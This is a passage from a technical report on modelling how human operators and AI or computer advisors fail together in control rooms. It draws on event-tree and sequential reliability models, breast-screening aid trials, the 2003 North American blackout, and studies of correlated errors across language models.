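Most experiments last an hour or so, while an operator may use the same advisor for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials addressed how people's behaviour changes as they use an algorithm. They distinguish the immediate effect of first seeing advice from the habituation effect, which is any further change after repeated use. A third effect, which they call skilling, is the change in people's unaided performance once they lose the advisor. If it is negative, an operator whose advisor stops responding will do worse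 than one who never had an advisor, so a simulation shouldn't automatically reset that operator to their old delay and error rate.

Wang and Baiocchi model growing automation bias with a simple formula:

P(agree with advice) = q + a + b × S

Here q is the chance of agreeing without seeing the advice, a is the immediate effect, and b is the most that habituation can add. S measures past exposure and starts at zero. After each decision, the program multiplies S by a number ρ between 0 and 1, then adds 1 − ρ if the person saw advice. With a high ρ, habits form and fade slowly.

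A modeller could use the same form for the chance of following wrong advice. If that chance starts at 20%, can rise to at most 40%, and ρ is 0.95, it reaches 33% after 20 assisted faults. These numbers are illustrative, and reliance may not grow at all. Wang and Baiocchi also model alert fatigue, in which people increasingly ignore the advice, and calibrated reliance, in which they adjust their reliance to how well the advice has worked.

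Even operators who learn from experience may trust an advisor too much on rare faults. A grid operator might see the advisor handle 50 routine overloads correctly before an unusual one occurs. The operator's trust will reflect the routine cases, but the advisor may be much less accurate on the unusual one. A simulation can model this by letting the operator's reliance carry over from one class of event to another.

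Repeated use can also affect what people think before they see the advice. In von Felten and colleagues' experiment, people using the advisor that favoured dengue gradually chose dengue more often in their first judgments. The researchers added this analysis after planning the study, so the result needs to be replicated. If operators pick up an advisor's bias, their diagnoses become a weaker check on its errors.

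### The chance of following wrong advice

A simulation needs the probability that an operator follows wrong advice, and this probability should depend on workload, experience and the time left. No experiment has measured all three in a control room, but a modeller can build the probability from two parts that are easier to estimate:

P(follows wrong advice) = 1 − P(finishes checking in time) × P(check reveals the error)

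This assumes that the operator always starts checking the advice and acts on it if time runs out. The first part can use the same lognormal formula as the operator delay. In the examples below, σ is 0.8 and the other inputs are invented.

| Situation | Time left | Median time to check | Check reveals error | Follows wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 10 min | 5 min | 80% | 35% |
| One alarm, less time | 4 min | 5 min | 80% | 69% |
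| Several alarms | 10 min | 10 min | 80% | 60% |
| One alarm, more experienced operator | 10 min | 3 min | 90% | 16% |

Time pressure has a large effect in this model, but in Rosbach and colleagues' study it didn't change how often the AI misled people. The two may be compatible, because ten seconds can be enough to estimate a percentage by eye, while checking a diagnosis against several instruments takes minutes. A modeller should run the simulation both with this effect and with a fixed probability, to see whether the choice changes the results.

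The simulation also needs the probability that operators accept correct advice after making an error, since advice they ignore can't help them. Faults that the advisor misses need a separate probability, because an operator who sees no warning has no diagnosis to check.

Simulator trials could supply these numbers. They would need enough wrong advice to measure how often operators follow it, but not so much that operators stop trusting the advisor. If 20 operators each received three wrong diagnoses among 20 faults and together followed 12 of the 60, the estimated rate of following wrong advice would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 32%. The true uncertainty would be larger because some operators are more trusting than others, so each operator's three responses would tend to be alike.

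## Calculating the chance that advisor and operator fail together

The advisor and operator fail together when the advisor gives wrong advice and the operator either follows it or has already made a wrong diagnosis. To calculate the chance of this, a modeller needs to know the advisor's error rate, the operator's own error rate, how the operator responds to advice, and whether the two tend to be wrong about the same faults.

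### An event tree for a nuclear advisor

Lee, Kim and Seong (2008), in *An analytical approach to quantitative effect estimation of operation advisory system*, calculated how computer support would change a nuclear plant operator's error rate. The support included an advisor that lists possible faults and their likely causes. They used an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step on whether the step succeeds or fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of reaching its end.

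For the diagnosis, their tree gives this equation:

P(correct) = b_c(f_c + f_w q) + b_w f_c r

- b_c and b_w are the chances that the operator's own diagnosis is correct or wrong.
- f_c and f_w are the chances that the advisor's diagnosis is correct or wrong.
- q is the chance that an operator with the right diagnosis keeps it when the advisor is wrong.
- r is the chance that an operator with the wrong diagnosis changes it when the advisor is right.

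The first half of the equation covers operators who start out right. They stay right if the advisor is also right (f_c), or if it is wrong and they stand by their own diagnosis (f_w q). The second half covers operators who start out wrong. They end up right only if the advice is correct (f_c) and they accept it (r), so if both are wrong, the final diagnosis is wrong. The chance that an operator who starts out right follows wrong advice is 1 − q, which is very roughly 10% to 40% in experiments on trained people.

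Suppose, using invented values, that the operator and the advisor each misdiagnose 5% of faults, q is 0.9 and r is 0.8. The chance of a correct diagnosis is then 0.95 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9) + 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.983, so the chance of failure is 0.017.

This calculation multiplies the operator's error rate by the advisor's, which assumes that their errors are independent. If each is wrong in 5% of events, both are wrong in one event in 400. If their errors are correlated, both could be wrong in 2% of events, or one in 50, while each is still wrong in 5%. Separate tests of the operator and the advisor would give the same results in both cases.

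| Operator's own diagnosis | Advisor | Chance that the final diagnosis is wrong | Share of events, independent errors | Share of events, both wrong in 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0% | 90.25% | 92% |
| Right | Wrong | 10% | 4.75% | 3% |
| Wrong | Right | 20% | 4.75% | 3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 100% | 0.25% | 2% |
| **All events** | | | **1.7% fail** | **2.9% fail** |

The failure rate rises from 1.7% to 2.9%, and joint failures more than triple, from 0.7% of events to 2.3%. The advisor is still worth having, because an operator without one would fail 5% of the time. But it now prevents only about two-fifths of the operator's failures instead of two-thirds.

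Lee and colleagues had no measurements of real advisors, so they assumed values too. They set both q and r to 0.5 for skilled operators and 0.3 for novices, and tried advisors that were right 95%, 99% and 99.9% of the time. In their scenario, a steam generator tube ruptures while faulty pressure sensors prevent the reactor from shutting down automatically, so the operator has to shut it down by hand. The table gives the chance that an operator using ordinary analogue instruments fails to do so.

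| | Skilled operator | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 1.74% | 2.33% |
| Advisor right 95% of the time | 2.92% | 3.81% |
| Advisor right 99% of the time | 1.66% | 2.21% |
| Advisor right 99.9% of the time | 1.40% | 1.81% |

The skilled operator's first two figures resemble the earlier 1.7% and 2.9% only by coincidence. Here the failure rate rises because the advisor is worse at diagnosis than the operator. The advisor corrects a fraction b_w f_c r of all diagnoses and spoils a fraction b_c f_w (1 − q). When q and r are both 0.5, it corrects more than it spoils only if it is more accurate than the operator. The skilled operator in this model misdiagnosed the fault less than 1% of the time, so an advisor that was wrong 5% of the time spoiled more diagnoses than it corrected.

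By the same rule, the advisor that is right 99% of the time should also do slight harm, but the published figure shows a slight improvement. Lee and colleagues ran the tree inside a larger network of probabilities, which evidently doesn't follow the equation exactly. They describe the model as a feasibility study and say its results depend heavily on the assumed values.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) still assumes independence. It considers a researcher who spots 80% of laboratory hazards and an AI that spots 70%, and multiplies their miss rates, 0.2 and 0.3, to get a 6% chance that both miss a hazard. With those miss rates, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 20%. At 20%, the AI would catch nothing that the researcher had missed. Radpour warns that correlated errors are the most dangerous kind, but the calculation leaves them out.

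### Why separate diagnoses fail together

The operator's and the advisor's errors can be correlated even when the two work separately, because both face the same faults and some faults are harder than others. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) lists independence among the standard assumptions in research on people and AI, and links it to an idealised setting in which neither sees the other's output.

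Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago with safety systems that run two programs, written by different teams for the same job, in the hope that one will work when the other fails. *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the evidence on whether such programs fail independently. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, groups of three that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions.

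Littlewood and colleagues explain the result with an invented example. Every program handles 99% of the inputs correctly. The remaining 1% are difficult, and a program's chance of failing on one of them ranges from 10% to 70%. A program picked at random fails on 0.58% of all inputs. If two programs failed independently, they would both fail on about 0.003% of inputs, but they both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many. The two programs fail independently on any given input, but if one fails, the input is probably a difficult one, so the other is likely to fail too.

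### The parallel model

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applied this reasoning to a person with an advisor, using the example of a computer aid in breast screening.

Their first model follows the procedure that best fits the aid's purpose. The reader examines the X-ray alone, then looks at the aid's marks, and then judges everything that either of them has found. This is a parallel arrangement, because the reader gets to judge a cancer if at least one of the two detects it. The system fails if both miss the cancer, or if the reader sees it but judges it harmless:

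P(failure) = P(both miss) + (1 − P(both miss)) × P(misjudges)

The chance that both miss it has an extra term for correlation:

P(both miss) = P(advisor misses) × P(operator misses) + covariance

The covariance measures whether the advisor and the operator tend to have trouble with the same events. Calculating it means subtracting the advisor's average miss rate from its miss rate on each event class, doing the same for the operator, multiplying the two differences, and averaging the products over all events. The covariance is positive if both do worse than usual on the same classes, and negative if each does well where the other does badly.

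The same model could describe a control room where either the advisor or the operator can notice a fault. These numbers are invented:

| Event class | Share of events | Advisor misses | Operator misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Hard | 20% | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| All events | 100% | 10% | 20% | 4% |

Multiplying the two average miss rates, 10% and 20%, gives a 2% chance that the advisor and operator both miss a fault. They actually both miss 4% of faults, and the covariance is the other 2 percentage points. If the operator also misjudges 5% of the faults that come to their attention, the total failure rate is 8.8%, compared with 6.9% if the misses were independent.

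An advisor with a different pattern of errors could do much better without being more accurate on average. If it missed 12.5% of the easy faults and none of the hard ones, it would still miss 10% overall, but only 1% of faults would get past both it and the operator. The covariance would be −1%. The two advisors would score the same if tested alone, but this one would leave only a quarter as many faults unnoticed when working with the operator.

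Strigini and colleagues decided this model was too restrictive. Readers may not notice and judge in separate steps, and researchers cannot observe what passes from one step to the next. The aid might also change how carefully readers look, or how they judge an area it has marked. The same doubts apply to an operator who sees the advisor's diagnosis on the screen from the start.

### The sequential model

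Their second model makes no assumptions about what goes on in the operator's head. The advisor produces its output first, and the operator then makes a decision with that output in view:

P(H fails) = P(H fails | M right)P(M right) + P(H fails | M wrong)P(M wrong)

H is the human operator, M is the machine advisor, and the vertical bar means "given that". The equation must hold because the advisor is always either right or wrong. The second half is the probability that both fail.

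These probabilities differ between event classes, so Strigini and colleagues apply the equation to each class and then weight the results by how common each class is. They also define an index, t(x), for each class x:

t(x) = P(H fails | M wrong) − P(H fails | M right)

If t is 0, operators in that class fail equally often whether the advisor is right or wrong. If t is 1, they fail whenever the advisor is wrong and never when the advisor is right. The overall failure rate for a class is its operators' failure rate when the advisor is right, plus the advisor's error rate multiplied by t.

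Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of cancer. They invented the figures but consider them realistic in size. In everyday screening, which they call the field profile, 90% of cases are easy and 10% are difficult.

| | Easy | Difficult | Field average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 90% | 10% | – |
| M wrong | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.104 |
| H fails when M is right | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
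| H fails when M is wrong | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.252 |
| t | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.086 |
| H fails overall | 0.143 | 0.605 | 0.189 |

The averages alone give a predicted failure rate of 0.166 + 0.104 × 0.086 = 0.175. Calculating each class separately gives 0.14 + 0.07 × 0.04 = 0.143 for easy cases and 0.40 + 0.41 × 0.50 = 0.605 for difficult ones. Weighting these by 90% and 10% gives 0.189. The difference of 0.014 is the covariance between the advisor's error rate and t, which is positive because the advisor is wrong more often in difficult cases, where each mistake also raises the failure rate more.

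The gap is larger for joint failures. The advisor is wrong and the reader fails in 4.8% of cases, about two and a half times the 2.0% expected if their failures were independent. About three-quarters of these joint failures come from the 10% of cases that are difficult. On a power grid, a storm could make difficult events much more common. If they made up half of all events and nothing else changed, the operator would fail in 37% of events, and joint failures would rise to 19%.

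The classes also show which improvements to an advisor are worth making. Cutting its error rate on easy cases by a factor of ten would lower the failure rate only from 0.189 to 0.187, while the same improvement on difficult cases would lower it to 0.171. Yet the advisor improved on easy cases would score better on an accuracy test, since it would be wrong in 4.7% of cases and the other in 6.7%. Even a perfect advisor would leave a failure rate of 0.166, because operators sometimes fail when the advice is right.

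However, t doesn't measure how much the advisor helps compared with having none. Operators who distrust an advisor and ignore it have a t of 0, but they might do as well as they would without it, or worse if it distracts them. Finding out requires comparing them with operators who have no advisor.

### Hard events and persuasive advice

The failures of advisor and operator can be correlated for two reasons. Some events are hard for both, so the operator would have been wrong even without the advice. The advisor can also mislead an operator who would otherwise have been right, either by giving a wrong diagnosis or by failing to give a warning.

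Records of how often operators and advisors agree may not show which of these is happening. For example, two control rooms might each handle 1,000 faults. In both, the advisor is wrong in 100 cases, and the operators fail in 50 of them. The advisor is right in the other 900 cases, and the operators fail in 90 of those.

In the first control room, the operators ignore the advisor. Of the 1,000 faults, 200 are hard, and on these the advisor and the operators are each wrong half the time, independently of each other. On the other 800, the advisor is always right and the operators are wrong 5% of the time.

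In the second control room, all the faults are equally hard to diagnose, and the operators would misdiagnose a quarter of them on their own. They give up a third of their correct diagnoses when the advisor is wrong, and fix 60% of their incorrect ones when it is right.

| Operator failures per 1,000 faults | Hard events | Persuasive advice |
|---|---|---|
| With the current advisor | 140 | 140 |
| With no advisor | 140 | 250 |
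| With a perfect advisor | 140 | 100 |

The two rooms have identical records and the same t, 0.4, but removing the advisor would make no difference in the first room and would raise failures by almost 80% in the second. Strigini and colleagues recognised that a high t may mean that the advice has a strong effect, or that the class mixes easier and harder events. They therefore suggest treating t only as a "coherence index", which describes how closely the operator's successes and failures match the advisor's.

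Recording what operators would have done without the advice can separate the two explanations. When the advisor is wrong, the operators' own diagnosis is wrong half the time in the first room and a quarter of the time in the second.

A British trial of a breast-screening aid collected data of this kind. Fifty readers judged the same X-rays, 60 of which showed cancer, with and without the aid. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) compared the cancers the aid marked correctly with those it missed.

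| Share of cancers that readers missed | Aid right | Aid wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the aid | 12.4% | 59.4% | 47 points |
| Without the aid | 14.0% | 57.1% | 43 points |

Over nine-tenths of the difference in the first row was already there when the same readers worked without the aid, so the row doesn't show that the aid's mistakes misled readers on a large scale. Most of the correlation came from cancers that were hard for both the aid and the readers. The aid and the unaided readers both missed the cancer in 14% of readings, whereas about 6% would be expected if their misses were independent.

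The aid had some influence on readers' decisions. When it was wrong, 89 decisions got worse with the aid and 73 got better. When it was right, 113 got worse and 147 got better. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.027). The researchers also observed some readers treating the absence of a mark as evidence that a patient was healthy, although the aid was only meant to draw attention to suspicious areas.

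Lee and colleagues' event tree also has no branch for an operator who starts out right, receives correct advice and still ends up wrong, or for one who starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and ends up right. In the trial, the first happened 113 times and the second 73 times. An analyst who estimates q and r from changed answers will therefore mistake some ordinary inconsistency for the effect of advice.

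### Counting the same evidence twice

The two causes of correlation can also combine. Suppose the operator and the advisor both rely on a pressure reading that makes a leak four times as likely as a blocked valve. Only the operator has also considered a flow reading, which makes a blocked valve eight times as likely as a leak. If the two faults were equally likely to begin with and the readings are independent, the evidence favours the valve by two to one. But the advisor reports a leak, and an operator who treats this as new evidence counts the pressure reading twice, so the odds appear to favour a leak by two to one.

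Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, call this mistake correlation neglect. Their mathematical model has parameters for how much of the advisor's evidence the person already has, how well the person allows for that overlap, and how much they trust the advisor. When the overlap is large and the person ignores it, a more capable advisor can make the person less accurate, because it supplies more evidence to count twice. Some distrust can then help by partly offsetting the double counting.

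Kong and colleagues tried to measure these tendencies by comparing how people responded to two advisors with different amounts of overlap. They used data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. People gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The data gave a precise estimate of trust but a poor estimate of whether people allowed for the overlap, because there was little overlap. The same approach might work better in control-room studies, because operators and advisors often work from the same instruments.

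### Estimating the numbers

One objection to the sequential model is that nobody can measure its inputs. In its most detailed form, the model needs, for every possible event, the advisor's error rate and the operator's failure rate with right and with wrong advice. No two faults are exactly alike, so there is never enough data on any of them. Littlewood and colleagues concede a similar point about software, where measuring the difficulty of one input would take many independently written programs.

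Strigini and colleagues propose that analysts sort events into classes by features that are easy to identify, then estimate one set of numbers for each class. If the mix of events in a trial differs from the mix in practice, analysts can keep the estimates and change only the weight given to each class. In the breast-screening example, 20% of the trial's cases were difficult, compared with 10% in practice, and the trial's failure rate was 23.5%. Changing the weights gives the 18.9% failure rate expected in practice.

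This only works if the events in each class are similar. If an analyst merged the easy and difficult cases into one class, readers would fail in 16% of cases when the advisor was right and 46% when it was wrong, so t would appear to be 0.31, although it is actually 0.04 for nine-tenths of the cases. The merged model would still give the correct overall failure rate of 18.9%, so a check against past data wouldn't expose the problem. But the model would predict that making the advisor ten times as reliable on easy cases would cut the failure rate to 17.2%, when the true figure is 18.7%.

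Researchers can sort events into useful classes by checking which ones people get wrong without help. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, did this with data from the British trial. They called a cancer difficult if at least half of the unaided readers had missed it, which gave them 45 easy cancers and 15 difficult ones. Most readers caught about 90% of the easy cancers and 29% of the difficult ones. The aid alone caught 82% and 27%, so classes based only on human errors also separated the cancers the aid usually caught from those it usually missed.

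The aid's effect also depended on the reader. With it, the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancers from healthy cases caught 1.6 percentage points more of the easy cancers, while the six best at this caught 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoffs for these groups after looking at the results, so other data would have to confirm this pattern. If it holds, a simulation may need different values of t for different operators as well as for different faults.

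Researchers could give operators a set of simulated infrastructure faults without an advisor, and run the advisor on the same faults separately. This would show which faults are hard for both, but not how operators respond to wrong advice. In the field profile, the advisor is wrong on a difficult case 4.1% of the time, so collecting 100 such errors would take about 2,400 cases unless researchers deliberately included wrong advice.

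*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) argues that independence is most plausible for easy cases, where people's mistakes are mostly random slips, but can fail when people and models share systematic weaknesses. If so, it makes sense to spend most of a limited trial measuring the hard classes.

Critics might also say that the numbers won't stay fixed, because operators may check less carefully once an advisor improves and so fail more often when it is wrong. They might conclude that only a realistic trial of the whole system can show how well it works. Strigini and colleagues accept that large changes could alter people's behaviour, but reply that such trials may not be feasible. With a model, analysts can at least use what is known about how people respond to more reliable machines, and vary the relevant input to see how much it matters. This is a reasonable defence of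 using the model to test assumptions, but it doesn't justify relying on a prediction for an advisor very different from the one in the trial.

When an input is missing, an analyst can still calculate the best and worst cases. *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, by Bishop and Strigini, takes a worst-case approach to pairs of programs when the difficulty of the inputs is only partly known. For an advisor, the simplest worst case is that operators never correct its mistakes. In the field profile, this would raise the failure rate from 18.9% to about 24%. If operators corrected every mistake, the rate would fall to about 14%. The analyst could therefore narrow the failure rate to between about 14% and 24% without knowing how operators respond to wrong advice, as long as the other inputs were right.

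## Failures shared through data feeds and across control rooms

An advisor and an operator can also fail together because they rely on the same data. If a sensor sticks or a computer stops updating, the advisor diagnoses a situation that has already changed, and an operator who checks the advice against the display sees numbers that agree with it.

Such failures matter even if they are rare. If an advisor and an operator are each wrong in 5% of events, independently, both are wrong in 0.25%. If bad data also mislead them both in 1% of events, both are wrong in about 1.25%, five times as often, while each one's own error rate rises only to about 6%.

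### The 2003 blackout in North America

On 14 August 2003, a cascade that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. *August 14th Blackout*, the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, traces it to failures at FirstEnergy, which ran the grid in northern Ohio, and at MISO, the regional coordinator that was supposed to warn FirstEnergy of trouble.

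MISO relied on a state estimator, a program that combines live measurements with a model of the grid to calculate voltages and power flows. Without it, MISO couldn't work out which lines would overload if another one failed. At about 12:15 the program gave a result with a large error because it still counted a disconnected line as in service. An analyst corrected this but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on before going to lunch. When MISO noticed and restarted them at about 14:40, the program failed again, because another line had tripped at 14:02 and the program still counted it as in service. An engineer suspected that line by 15:09, but a MISO operator made the same mistake as the program and said the line was in service, so neither could correct the other. MISO took another 20 minutes to phone a neighbouring coordinator and check.

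FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. The main server failed at 14:41, and a backup took over with the software still stalled, then failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. They hadn't asked the control room whether the alarms were working. Nothing warned the operators that the system had stopped producing alarms, so the failure looked like normal operation. Some paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

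Three major lines then hit trees and tripped, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. The rest of FirstEnergy's control system was still collecting mostly valid measurements and sending them to its neighbours. The operators could have found the tripped lines by searching through their screens, but they didn't know they needed to.

American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, called FirstEnergy at 14:32 about a brief trip on a line the two companies shared. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and didn't pursue the matter. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its own equipment and got the same answer. A minute later, AEP dismissed some of its own evidence as a "fluke". MISO and a nuclear plant both called FirstEnergy at about 15:36. It was 15:42 before a FirstEnergy operator told the technicians that nothing seemed to be updating.

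By 15:46, the only way to avoid the blackout might have been to cut off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. Nobody did it, and at 16:06 another major line tripped and the cascade spread out of control.

### What a longer or shorter delay would miss

FirstEnergy's operators realised that their grid was in trouble about 40 minutes after the first of the three trips, and the uncontrolled cascade began 61 minutes after that first trip. In a simulation with a 40-minute operator delay and a 61-minute time window, the operator would succeed. A modeller could lengthen the delay until the operator failed, but a faster operator would then appear to be the remedy.

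The silent alarms were a bigger problem than slow responses. An advisor that worked from the alarm log would have had nothing to diagnose, and halving the delay after an alarm has no effect if the alarm never sounds. An advisor that read the measurements directly could have reported the 15:05 trip almost at once, but the operators would still have had to believe it over their alarms. They had already rejected AEP's report of a tripped line because their own alarms were silent.

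A delay-only model also usually draws a new delay for each fault. If an alarm system is out of action 1% of the time and the program draws outages separately for each of three lines, the operator misses all three alarms in one case in a million, compared with one in 100 if a single outage covers all three.

The same gap exists in models based on error probabilities. Wang and colleagues cite the 2003 blackout, including its failed alarms, as evidence that human error matters, but their cascade model calculates error only from time and stress. While five or fewer lines have failed, the model's error probability is 0.001. SPAR-H's multiplier of 50 for missing or misleading displays would raise it to about 0.05. With the weight the model gives to early errors, the higher probability would cut the chance of stopping the cascade at each step by about half, instead of by 1%.

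### An agent-based model of the blackout

Cunningham and Roque, in *Adapting an Agent-Based Model of Socio-Technical Systems*, simulate the people who could have stopped the blackout. Their model turns the afternoon into four tasks, and success at any of them prevents the full blackout:

| Task | Who has to do it | Difficulty (0 to 5) | Result of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow up AEP's first call | FirstEnergy | 4.5 | Normal operation |
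| Get the state estimator working and act on it | MISO | 2.5 | Lower voltage on some lines |
| Follow up AEP's second call | FirstEnergy | 3 | Outages in Cleveland |
| Act once the problem is obvious | FirstEnergy | 3.5 | Outages in Cleveland and Akron |

Each agent has a competence score made up of a base level between 0.5 and 4.5, a random amount, and a small bonus for talking to a neighbour. The agent succeeds if its score is at least as high as the task's difficulty. Cunningham and Roque ran every combination of base levels, 12,500 runs in all, and 29.2% ended in the full blackout.

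None of the runs ended with outages limited to Cleveland and Akron. FirstEnergy's agent keeps the same score throughout a run, so if it fails the third task, its score must be below 3 and it can't pass the fourth. Full blackouts fell to 17.7% when a different agent took over for the last task, and to 11.5% when a new agent took each task.

The second improvement is probably slightly overstated. Using a new agent for each later task can't affect the first task, yet success at the first task doubled from 10% to 20%, so something else must have differed between the runs. If first-task success had stayed at 10%, about 13% of runs would have ended in a blackout.

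The bigger problem is that the model gives each new agent an independent chance of success. At FirstEnergy, a colleague taking over would have faced the same failed alarms. The model accounts for the data failures only in the difficulty scores, which Cunningham and Roque estimated themselves. A better test would make one variable, "alarms working", affect every agent in the control room. Handing over a task would then help much less, unless the new agent had another source of information.

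### False readings in a nuclear simulator

FirstEnergy's operators lacked information. False information could be worse, because it gives the operator a reason to think all is well. Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, tested this in the Idaho National Laboratory's control-room simulator. A crew of two licensed operators dealt with two kinds of accident in which a reactor loses cooling water. They faced each kind three times, once with correct indicators and twice with some indicators falsely showing normal conditions. The researchers mixed in other faults so the crew wouldn't learn what to expect.

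The reactor core had enough cooling in every run, and the false readings did not significantly change how the operators rated their workload or performance. The operators noticed that some indicators didn't match their actions, and joked after one run that it could be a cyber-attack. They said their job was to follow the procedures and make the plant safe, and that diagnosis could wait until the plant was stable.

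This result is encouraging, but the study is very small. A crew that failed half the time would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding in all four false-reading runs. The runs with correct indicators also always came first, when the operators were still struggling to find the right panels. This order may have hidden some of the harm from the false indicators.

Automatic safety systems also helped to keep the reactor safe. Automatic protection on a grid disconnects lines, which saves the equipment but can spread the cascade, so the result is weak evidence that grid operators would cope equally well. The crew also had no advisor. An advisor that used the same false indicators could have indicated that the plant was normal just as the operators were starting to doubt it.

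### Two control rooms with the same advisor

Errors can also spread between control rooms if they use the same advisor. Suppose the advisor is wrong in 5% of events, and each of two operators in neighbouring control rooms follows wrong advice 60% of the time. The 60% rate is higher than the 10% to 40% suggested earlier for trained operators who can check the advice, but it could be realistic with several alarms and little time. In this simplified example, operators never fail when the advice is right.

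Suppose two control rooms each have an AI advisor that is wrong in 5% of events, and each operator follows wrong advice 60% of the time, independently of the other operator. Each operator then fails in 5% × 60% = 3% of events. If the advisors err independently, both operators fail in 3% × 3% = 0.09% of events. If the advisors always make the same errors, both operators fail in 5% × 60% × 60% = 1.8% of events, which is 20 times as often. Each control room's own failure rate is 3% in both cases, so a trial in one control room couldn't show the difference.

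The factor of 20 is one divided by the advisor's error rate, and it doesn't depend on how often operators follow wrong advice. A more accurate advisor lowers both figures but increases the ratio between them. If the advisor were wrong in only 1% of events, shared errors would make double failures 100 times as common as independent errors would.

The 1.8% also holds only if the operators decide independently after receiving the wrong advice. If the same explanation always persuaded both or neither, they would fail together in 3% of events. Joint failure matters most when a cascade crosses a boundary, because the second control room might otherwise contain what the first one missed.

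### How often language models share errors

Real advisors will fall somewhere between these extremes. Two copies of a language model can give different answers to the same question, and models from different companies often make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two models are both wrong:

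P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. The second term is the covariance. For two models that are each wrong 5% of the time, the formula becomes 0.25% + ρ × 4.75%.

Several studies have measured ρ, though not for fault diagnosis. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model on forecasting questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compares 15 models on a mix of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and reports correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true-or-false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal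 activity, and found correlations of 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them.

In Kim's study of the simulated chemical plant, the errors of language models and a conventional classifier were only weakly correlated, at about 0.08. In 1,050 comparisons, the language models were wrong 371 times and the classifier 175 times. Both were wrong about 76 times, compared with the 62 expected if their errors were independent. Kim chose a classifier that often disagreed with the language models, so other pairs may have more errors in common.

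Putting these correlations into the two-control-room example gives:

| The two advisors | Correlation | Both advisors wrong | Both operators fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.25% | 0.09% |
| Language model and classifier (from Kim's data) | 0.08 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Different model families (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.26 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Different model families (Chen) | 0.46 | 2.4% | 0.9% |
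| Same model family (Chen) | 0.53 | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Copies of one model, forecasting | 0.68 | 3.5% | 1.25% |
| Identical errors | 1 | 5% | 1.8% |

On these numbers, replacing copies of one model with models from different families would prevent between a quarter and three-fifths of the double failures. The range is wide because the studies used different models and tasks. A modeller should try the whole range, since exam questions test what a model learned in training, while fault diagnosis also depends on live readings. Two advisors that receive the same readings and choose from the same list of faults could share more errors than they do on an exam.

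More accurate advisors may have more highly correlated errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that more accurate ones tended to share more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The correlation for advisors that are wrong only 5% of the time may therefore be near the top of the range.

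The closest test of language models on equipment faults, *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), points to a weakness that several advisors could share. The researchers asked 29 models which maintenance action fits a set of alarm conditions. When they inverted the conditions so that the original answer became wrong, the leading model still chose it 63% of the time. If other models also match familiar patterns instead of checking the conditions, they could all give wrong advice when a plant behaves unusually. People seem to make different mistakes. Leading models correctly answered ten of the 12 questions that none of the human practitioners got right.

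With three or more control rooms, correlations between pairs aren't enough to estimate how often all the advisors fail together. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems. An estimate based on the correlations between every pair of models was only 2.3%. The result rests on 17 problems, but it suggests that all models get some of the same questions wrong. A simulation of many control rooms should therefore include a class of events in which all the advisors are wrong.

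### Separate data, different models and a phone call

Separating the data and using different models each remove a different kind of shared error. Suppose that, of the advisor's 5% error rate, two percentage points come from bad data and three from the model's own mistakes. Assume also that different models' own mistakes have a correlation of 0.46.

| Arrangement | Both advisors wrong | Both operators fail |
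|---|---|---|
| Same data, same model | 5% | 1.8% |
| Same data, different models | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| Separate data, same model | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| Separate data, different models | 1.5% | 0.55% |

Neither change alone brings the rate close to the 0.09% for independent advisors, and with both it is still six times as high. A second copy isn't enough. FirstEnergy's backup server, for example, was a separate machine, but it took over the software that had already stalled.

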